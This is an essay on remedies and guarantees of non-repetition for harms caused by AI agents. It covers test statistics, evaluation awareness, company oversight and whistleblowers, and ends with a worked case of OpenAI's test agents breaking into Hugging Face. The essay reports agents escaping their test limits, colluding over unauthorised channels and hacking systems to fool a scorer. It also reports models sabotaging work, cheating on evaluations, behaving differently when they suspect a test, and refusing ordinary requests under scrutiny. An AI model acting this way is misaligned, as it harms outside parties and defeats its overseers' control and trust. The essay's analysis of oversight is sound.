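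Good results on one behaviour are also weak evidence about another. UK AISI tested whether models working as research agents would carry on with sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of its exercise. Later training can also undo the gains. Anthropic reduced several narrow failures in an experiment that used AI to design retraining methods, but did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive training on other tasks.

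### Withdrawing the model

Withdrawing a model doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, and it can be fast if the developer hosts the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. This shows that a government can get a leading model switched off, although the directive was not a remedy for any victim. Like deletion, withdrawal cuts off careful users, so it makes sense only if the harm is grave and narrower measures have failed or would take too long.

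A developer can keep using a model after customers lose access to it. All the Anthropic incidents happened during testing, some with versions the company had not released. An order to withdraw a model should therefore also cover internal use, and allow only the sealed testing that investigators need.

A developer can also decide not to release a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is a good sign that companies can apply a stopping rule even when it means giving up a planned release. But OpenAI wrote the standards,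 ran the tests and judged the results, and it could change the standards without anyone else's approval.

### How much a clean test proves

The 3 ÷ n rule behind the screening firm's closing test comes from a short calculation. Suppose an agent fails in a proportion p of its tasks and each test is independent. The chance that n tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

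(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 passes in a row. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, that many tests would all pass about one time in twenty.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per day at a million tasks |
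|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The right-hand column is a worst case, and the true number may be zero. Still, a developer whose agent has passed 30,000 tests cannot rule out 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. If the agent fails once during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim would take about 47,000 tests.

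Long tasks make this testing expensive. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 30,000 runs would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, if done one at a time. A developer could finish them in under two weeks by running 1,000 copies at once, but few outside testers could afford to.

Test runs are also rarely independent, because a tester typically writes a limited number of scenarios and runs each one many times. If 300 scenarios run 100 times each and the model behaves much the same way each time it meets a given scenario, the 30,000 runs contain little more information than 300, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100. Anthropic's main measurement of biased reasoning used 12 scenarios with five runs each. If all 60 runs had been clean, the bound would have been about 5 per cent treating the runs as independent, but about 22 per cent counting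 only the 12 scenarios.

Real failures cluster in the same way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved such actions. That is 21 per cent of its runs, compared with one of the other 79, or about 1 per cent. The overall rate of 8 per cent therefore describes none of the models well.

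### When the model suspects a test

The 3/n bound assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

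Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 30,000 clean tests, only the other 1,200 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its failure rate in that case is 3/1,200, or 1 in 400. At a million real tasks a day, none of which looks like a test, the record would be compatible with up to 2,500 failures a day, rather than the 100 we would get by counting all 30,000 tests.

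A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, the models did severe harm only when they had concluded that some part of the environment was fake, so suspicion may have inflated the failure rate. Evaluators of the remedy therefore have to measure whether suspicion makes the behaviour in question more or less frequent.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has barely tried to do this. Its tools examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But that figure does not reveal whether the choices became better or worse. The criticism is fair, because the company could have compared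 the rates of harm with and without those signs. Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, and whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum.

One solution is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models could reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI found no sabotage when it applied the method to three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. An outside tester could also rerun real tasks from the deployer's logs, with personal data removed and every action simulated. A court should ask for results from both kinds of test, and treat a clean result from obviously artificial tests as weak evidence.

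### Three ways to word a guarantee

The letting agency could promise its tenants any of these:

- **A failure rate:** "The agent will send money to an unconfirmed account in fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments."
- **A process:** "Before a new version handles payments, an independent tester will send it 3,000 fraudulent emails and publish the result."
- **A stopping rule:** "If the agent pays an unconfirmed account, it loses access to the bank within an hour, and an independent tester decides when to restore it."

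The promised rate comes closest to what tenants care about, but it is almost impossible to enforce against a small deployer. If the agency makes 500 payments a year, it would need 60 years without a mistake to show that it had kept its promise. A large deployer makes enough payments to measure the rate, but a company that makes a million payments a day could misdirect nearly 100 of them every day without breaking the promise.

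Anyone can check within a day whether a company followed a process it promised. But the company can follow every step and still cause harm, as the United States could have done with the leaflets it offered in LaGrand. Anthropic audited its models before release, but the audits did not reveal misalignment as serious as the incidents did. None of its tests had given a model both mixed signals about whether the setting was real and a task with no permitted solution. A process also goes out of date, so the promise should require the company to add a test for every new kind of failure.

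The stopping rule works even when nobody has measured the failure rate or found the cause. But it takes effect only after there is another victim, so grave harm needs an additional process. The rule also gives the company a reason not to notice failures. The agency's tenants, or their bank, should therefore be able to trigger the stop themselves, and somebody outside the company should decide whether an event counts, because the company may argue about the circumstances. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after UK AISI's tests, an OpenAI spokesperson said they took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".

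The threshold for stopping an agent has to fit the scale of its use. At a million tasks a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a rule that stops the agent at the first failure would trigger after about 14 minutes. That is the right result if the failure is a fatal drug dose, because an agent with that failure rate should not be doing the job. If the failure is a misfiled email, the rule could instead stop the agent on any day with more than 130 failures. With a true average of 100 a day, chance alone would trigger this rule less than once a year, but a doubling of the failure rate would usually trigger it within a day. These figures assume that people detect every failure. If they detect only half, the threshold should be based on an average of about 50 a day.

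For serious harm, the guarantee should consist mainly of a stopping rule, along with a promised process to make failure less likely. A promised failure rate is most useful for setting the rule's threshold.

### Successor models and open weights

A guarantee about one model can lapse within months, as GPT-4.5's short availability in OpenAI's API showed, and the next model may be less safe. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. On the company's later measure of biased reasoning, Mythos Preview had a mean score of about 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations cheated sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. UK AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

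The guarantee should therefore cover whatever system does the job, as the order against the screening firm does. Even a single product can use more than one model. According to Pogorelec, when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A promise about Fable 5.2 alone would not cover those answers. The company should also rerun the agreed tests whenever it changes the model, the safeguards or the permissions, and should keep the old version so that a tester can compare the two.

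A company can promise now to test every successor model before using it, and to stop if the old failure comes back, even though it cannot promise a failure rate for a model that does not exist yet. The obligation should end at some point, perhaps after three successive models have passed and two years have gone by without a confirmed repeat. Otherwise an early mistake would burden the company long after the fault had gone.

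These measures don't work for published weights, because the developer can't recall them. The developer can release a retrained version, but it can't make anyone switch to it, and further training by others may undo the safety training.

When a model has open weights, preventing a repeat depends mostly on the deployer's guarantee, because the deployer can limit permissions and require human approval regardless of who controls the model. A letting agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computer can still promise that no tenant's bank details will change until someone has phoned the tenant.

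## Reforming the organisation that built or ran the agent

Changes to a model or its permissions last only as long as the organisation maintains them. The letting agency can promise to phone tenants before changing their bank details, but if the manager thinks the calls waste time, staff will stop making them. Human rights bodies face the same difficulty with armies and police forces, where a new rule or a new commander may not change the habits that led to the abuse.

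### What the UN's experts recommend

The UN General Assembly's list in principle 23 includes protecting human rights defenders and reforming armies, courts and laws. It omits vetting, which means screening officials' past conduct to decide whether they should keep their posts. Vetting comes from a separate set of UN principles on combating impunity.

Pablo de Greiff (2015), then the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, gave the list some order in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion of truth, justice, reparation*. He argued that non-recurrence is a function that many different measures can serve, so no general policy fits every country. A government can offer a combination of deliberate steps that makes repetition less likely. The steps fall into the spheres of state institutions, civil society, and culture and personal dispositions. No single step is likely to be enough,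 but some step is always available, so neither cost nor complexity excuses doing nothing.

De Greiff was writing about mass violations, which have a pattern and some organisation behind them. A series of incidents at the same company may have both, unlike a single misdirected deposit. In that case, the three spheres translate fairly well into the company's structure, the outsiders who can check on it, and the habits of its staff. Anthropic's reviewers, who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, had a problem of habits, which restructuring the company would not have fixed.

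Suppose a city's housing benefits office lets an agent suspend payments it classifies as suspicious, and the agent wrongly cuts off 600 families. The table shows what each institutional measure could mean for that office and for an AI developer.

| Measure | AI developer | Benefits office | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control | A board committee with no product duties can block a release | Elected councillors decide what the agent may do alone | Look for something they refused |
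| Vetting | Review the managers who approved the faulty release | Review the officials who ignored complaints | Check that the reviewers did not report to them |
| Codes of conduct | Publish the conditions for stopping a model | Publish the rules for suspending a payment | Compare the text with the last ten incidents |
| Training | Engineers study the company's own incidents | Caseworkers practise overruling the agent | Plant wrong suspensions or warnings and count the catches |
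| Protection of defenders | Staff and outside researchers can report faults without losing jobs or access | Caseworkers and welfare advisers can do the same | Ask them anonymously whether they would |
| Law reform | Void contracts that forbid people to disclose an incident | Require a human decision before any suspension | Draw suspensions at random and look for the decision |

Researchers have limited evidence on whether the original measures work, and the best of it concerns torture. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) compared 16 countries over three decades. Safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer, reduced torture the most, provided that the police followed them in practice. Prosecutions and visits by independent monitors also helped, but complaints bodies had no measurable effect. If these findings also apply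 to AI agents, the benefits office should focus on the human decision before a suspension and expect little from a complaints form.

Training has a weaker record. Evaluators who studied the New York police department's training on unconscious bias found in 2020 that officers understood the subject better afterwards, but could not show that racial disparities in stops and arrests had changed. De Greiff suggests more specific training, in which judges study the judiciary's own part in past violations. An AI company could easily train staff on its own incident reports in the same way.

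Civilian control of an army depends on expertise. De Greiff recommends a truly civilian defence ministry, not just a civilian minister, and notes that armies keep their privileges partly because few outsiders understand defence policy. A board committee without its own engineers is in much the same position as a lone civilian minister, because it depends on the people it oversees for all its information.

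### Vetting people and vetting agents

*Promotion of truth, justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence* (de Greiff, 2015) acknowledges that vetting is popular with reformers despite its poor record. Between 1999 and 2002, a UN mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina screened about 23,000 police officers, using war crimes databases, witness statements and field offices across the country. It identified about 200 officers with questionable backgrounds and removed some 60 of them on human rights grounds. In Liberia, officials printed the names of serving officers in national newspapers and received four complaints, all false. Kenya set out to vet 80,000 police officers and after a year had finished with the 198 most senior, a pace at which vetting the whole force would have taken about 400 years.

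De Greiff doubts that vetting deters anyone. He sees its value in breaking up networks, because some people would have behaved decently outside the structure they worked in. The same reasoning applies to companies. If a manager whose bonus depends on the release date also decides whether a safety test counts, dismissing that manager will achieve little, because the successor will have the same bonus. It is better to give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

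Some of the cheaper alternatives to mass vetting suit AI agents better than they suit people:

- Burundi did not know how many police officers it had. In 2008 it held a census, issued service cards and told citizens they could ask any officer for identification. A company or public body could start with a list of its agents, who answers for each one, and what each can open or spend. The list would also expose agents that everybody had forgotten, much as Burundi's census exposed officers who drew a salary but did not exist.
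- Argentina let civil society groups comment on promotions to the highest military ranks, and officers with murky pasts chose to retire. For an agent, promotion means wider permissions. The benefits office could publish its plan to let the agent suspend payments without approval, and invite welfare advisers to submit cases it had got wrong.
- Poland in the late 1990s punished officials only for lying about their collaboration with the secret police. A regulator could likewise go easy on a deployer that discloses past incidents and reserve its penalties for concealment, though not where the harm was grave.

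### What a company can do that a state cannot

Kenya could not escape the African Court's orders by pointing to a change of government, because it was still the same state. But a company can escape an order by dissolving, and its founders can then start another with a copy of the model weights. It can also move to a country whose courts won't enforce the order, or sell the model. Under American law, someone who buys a company's assets generally doesn't take on its obligations, unless the buyer agreed to them or is really the same business under a new name.

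An order can block some of the ways a company might escape it. FTC orders normally bind a company's successors and require it to report a merger, sale or dissolution. An order about an agent should also require notice before any transfer of the weights, and allow the transfer only if the buyer accepts the same duties. It should name the people in charge, so that they remain bound if the company is dissolved. These measures do little once a copy of the weights has reached a buyer abroad.

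Courts can appoint a receiver to run a company, a power no human rights court has over a state. But a state usually has a parliament, an opposition and a press that can push for reform from inside, whereas a private company's users have no vote.

### Police departments under court order

In 1994, three years after Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King, Congress allowed the US Justice Department to sue police forces with a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. An independent monitor, paid by the city, usually reports to the judge on each reform.

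Li Sian Goh's *Going Local* (2020) compared police killings before and after various kinds of federal intervention. Killings fell by about 29 per cent under consent decrees with court-appointed monitors, but there was no clear fall under interventions without them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the Justice Department picks forces in crisis, which might have improved anyway. That is less likely to explain the difference between monitored and unmonitored cases.

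Cleveland is an example of a police force relapsing after reform. The Justice Department began examining the force in 2000 and left in 2005, after the city rewrote its policy on the use of force. No court order or independent monitor was in place during that period. In December 2014 the department again found a pattern of excessive force, and the city accepted a consent decree the following year.

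Intervention can also do damage. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, in *Policing the Police* (2020), found that federal investigations of police departments reduced crime on average, except in five cities where a notorious incident had come first. Police in those cities sharply cut back their contact with the public, and Devi and Fryer estimate almost 900 additional homicides over two years. A developer under public scrutiny might similarly have its agents refuse ordinary requests. Whoever supervises the reform should therefore measure how much useful work the agents stop doing, as well as the harm they cause.

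Decrees also depend on the government that enforces them. In May 2025 the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss its decree with Minneapolis, which it had negotiated after a police officer murdered George Floyd, and the judge did. The city still had to reform because it had made a separate enforceable agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. This seems to support De Greiff's advice that civilian oversight works better through several channels.

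### Boeing's agreement without a monitor

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and drop it after some years if the company reforms. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and bereaved families, and to strengthen its compliance programme. Some agreements require the company to pay for an outside monitor, but Boeing's did not, and the company reported on its own progress.

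On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice ended. Factory workers had left out four bolts. This was a manufacturing failure, so it was not strictly a repeat of the fraud that led to the agreement. But in May the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build the compliance programme it had promised. Boeing disputed this.

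Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed instead to a compliance consultant hired by Boeing. O'Connor said he thought this settlement inadequate, but he dismissed the case that November, nearly five years after the first agreement, and Boeing had still not had a monitor.

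A monitor's findings may never become public. After HSBC's 2012 settlement over money laundering, an American appeals court allowed the monitor's report to stay secret. Victims of an AI agent should ask for the original order to require the monitor's reports to be published, because they may not get publication later.

### Repeat breaches of FTC orders

FTC orders last long enough to show whether companies comply with them. Google accepted one in 2011 and paid $22.5 million the next year for breaking it. Twitter accepted one the same year and paid $150 million in 2022. Facebook's order became final in 2012, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. These cases show that a 20-year order does not always stop a large company from reoffending, but not how often orders fail, because companies that comply get little publicity.

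Facebook's order required an outside assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found the controls effective, even though its assessment covered a period when the company already knew that data on tens of millions of users had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The 2019 settlement tried to fix this. Assessors now have to do their own sampling and testing and may not rely primarily on what management tells them, and the FTC has a say in choosing them. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had broken the new order too, citing gaps that the new assessor had found.

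### The promises of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have fought the change in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to in return for commitments, and Delaware obtained similar ones. The charity keeps control of the company. On safety and security questions, directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. The charity board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and OpenAI must stay in California.

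This power to halt releases is the closest thing yet to civilian control of an AI developer. But it is more like having a civilian minister than a civilian ministry, because nearly all of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect, though the committee's chair did not. The power also does little about agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion. California is now suing over that intrusion.

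The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it also includes protections against agents accidentally getting into systems, and that President Trump plans a ten-person oversight board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

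In December the administration gave the companies until 31 December to have internal safety teams and outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standards for their controls and the board reviews will follow in January. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the standards they should audit against are settled.

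Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is "putting the cart before the horse", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statement, but an AI auditor often has no comparable record to check against.

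De Greiff's remarks on treaties apply to voluntary promises in general. Governments sometimes ratify a human rights treaty for show, and their conduct may even get worse afterwards. But ratification can also improve conduct over time if campaigners hold the government to its word. The accord could likewise improve the companies' conduct if the auditors' findings reach the public, because journalists and state attorneys general could then use them to hold the companies to their promises.

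Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves.

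The charge has some basis. Compliance costs weigh more on a small firm than on Anthropic, and in October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would have overridden some state laws. For that reason Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stricter rules, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

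The November plan is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because the waiting period and the power to block training would apply to Anthropic first. A fair test of a company's proposal is whether the government could use it against that company without its consent. The November plan passes that test, while the October draft barely passes.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), on the risks from the company's own models, partly answers Cotra by making numbered claims. One is that expected harm from known misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers intend, is low. Another is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. But these are judgements about probability, and no single observation would refute them.

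METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and the changes made after its comments were minor.

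| What METR concluded | What it could not establish |
|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe in July was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough | That safeguards or alignment training would keep it low as models improve |
| Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, given examples left out of the public version | How many similar examples the internal version also left out |
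| The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |

The agreement on the headline is less useful to a victim than it sounds, because reassurance that depends on a model's limits lasts only until the next model comes out. The second row is more useful because it shows what even a lightweight review can do when the reviewer has access to non-public information. Still, this review would not meet the rule that the FTC imposed on Facebook's assessors in 2019, since METR had only management's account to rely on, as Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged.

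Access has since improved. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had company hardware, desks and almost the same use of Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The first resulting review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came in November and drew on extensive non-public data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The two reviews covered different subjects, so better access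 may not fully explain the sharper disagreement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It is small, and Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Gyges wrote before the new terms and before METR published its criticisms. Those criticisms are decent evidence that METR will say unwelcome things, but they don't change Anthropic's power to withdraw its authority. A remedial order should fix the reviewer's access so that the company can't end it after a bad review.

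Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those supervisors work for the state and are backed by its powers, but even they can fail. The American banking regulator's own review in 2017 found that its examiners at Wells Fargo had known in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about staff gaming sales targets and had not followed them up. The bank's staff went on opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

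METR's experience also varies across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents working inside AI companies. Nvidia and SpaceX, the accord's other two signatories, will not have had that experience when they hire auditors.

### Protecting insiders

Employees made the complaints at Wells Fargo, and many of the best warnings about AI systems also come from employees. De Greiff's first recommendation for protecting human rights defenders is to stop persecuting them. The equivalent for a company is to stop punishing people who report faults, though the company and the person who made the report may disagree about whether any punishment took place.

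OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that this was a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

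Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the fired researchers sent their open letter to two advisory groups and to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the 2025 agreements empowered to halt releases. The researchers wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

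Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a genuine confidentiality rule and still enforce it more strictly against people who embarrass it. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone for a similar disclosure unrelated to safety. Either way, an engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an evaluator will be more careful about what to tell the next one.

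California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers only partial protection. It forbids large developers to retaliate against safety staff who reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger and report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, or reports of lesser harms, such as a benefits agent wrongly suspending payments.

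A remedy that relies on outside reviewers should therefore put them on the list. The company and the reviewer can agree in writing on what staff may safely disclose. If the company still wants to dismiss someone over contact with the reviewer, an arbitrator whom the company did not choose alone should read the messages in private and decide the case before the dismissal takes effect. The employee could lose access to confidential files in the meantime but would keep their salary.

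## A worked case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents got past the limits OpenAI had set and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies published technical accounts, which provide enough evidence to judge OpenAI's response against each form of reparation and to draft the order a court could make.

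### What the agents reached

OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do at their most capable. An internal research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

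The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of its tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck on them kept trying. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

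OpenAI had several chances to step in beforehand. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advises that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents had taken over |
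| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production passwords and keys, some internal data and four private code repositories. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets the agents accessed were test solutions stored in five datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. A customer of the cloud company Modal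 was also affected.

The harm could have been much worse. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee noticed that the agents issued destructive cloud commands only in a mode that simulates the result. By the UN Guiding Principles' criteria, the scope was small and most of the damage was reparable, because a company can replace a stolen key. But it can't recall copied code, and the agents had passed some of what they took through public websites.

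### The response compared with the forms of reparation

The table leaves out rehabilitation, which hardly applies because the agents harmed computer systems and not people's health.

| Form | What OpenAI did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation | Stopped the hacking tests, locked away the research model and paused some training | Thorough, but weeks late |
| Restitution | Removed material the agents had stored on another service, and offered Hugging Face its models for defence | Partial, since Hugging Face repaired its own systems |
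| Compensation | Mentioned no payment in its August post | No evidence that it paid |
| Notice | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and said it would tell the owners of the other services | Quick once it knew |
| Truth | Published a technical report and let in outside investigators | The best part, with a gap about its own staff |
| Apology | Wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" | Admits the facts but doesn't apologise |
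| Non-repetition | Announced new safeguards on 26 August | Specific, but OpenAI checks most of them itself |

**Cessation.** Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI's agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model or its close relatives. Such reports should be checked, because on 29 July staff found one more version and shut it down.

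OpenAI didn't withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents using it had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The version on sale has safeguards that the test version lacked. In OpenAI's experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a reasonable case for a measure narrower than withdrawal, but the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

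The worse failure was on 27 June, when staff had traced the alert to the right test but did not stop it. Stopping it then would probably have prevented the attack two weeks later.

**Restitution.** Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced its keys and fixed the vulnerabilities. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account and gave it special access to models for cyber defence. These measures help but do not restore anything. In its August post, OpenAI did not say whether it had destroyed its copies of the four code repositories or whether the private data was still public. OpenAI may have to keep a sealed copy as evidence for now, but Hugging Face is entitled to know who holds one.

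**Compensation.** Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI in July for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to provide the computing power.

The $100 million Delangue asked for looks far larger than Hugging Face's own loss. If 50 people spent four weeks on the response at $5,000 a week each, that would cost $1 million. Even ten times that, to allow for outside specialists and rebuilt servers, would be a tenth of what he asked for. Most of the money would in effect have been a guarantee of non-repetition for the whole industry. A victim may reasonably ask for that, but it doesn't replace an itemised bill. Hugging Face may have preferred not to send one because the two companies do business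 with each other.

**Notice.** OpenAI told Hugging Face as soon as it connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already disclosed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the other services but did not name them. Forlini notes that the public first learned of Modal's involvement from Reuters.

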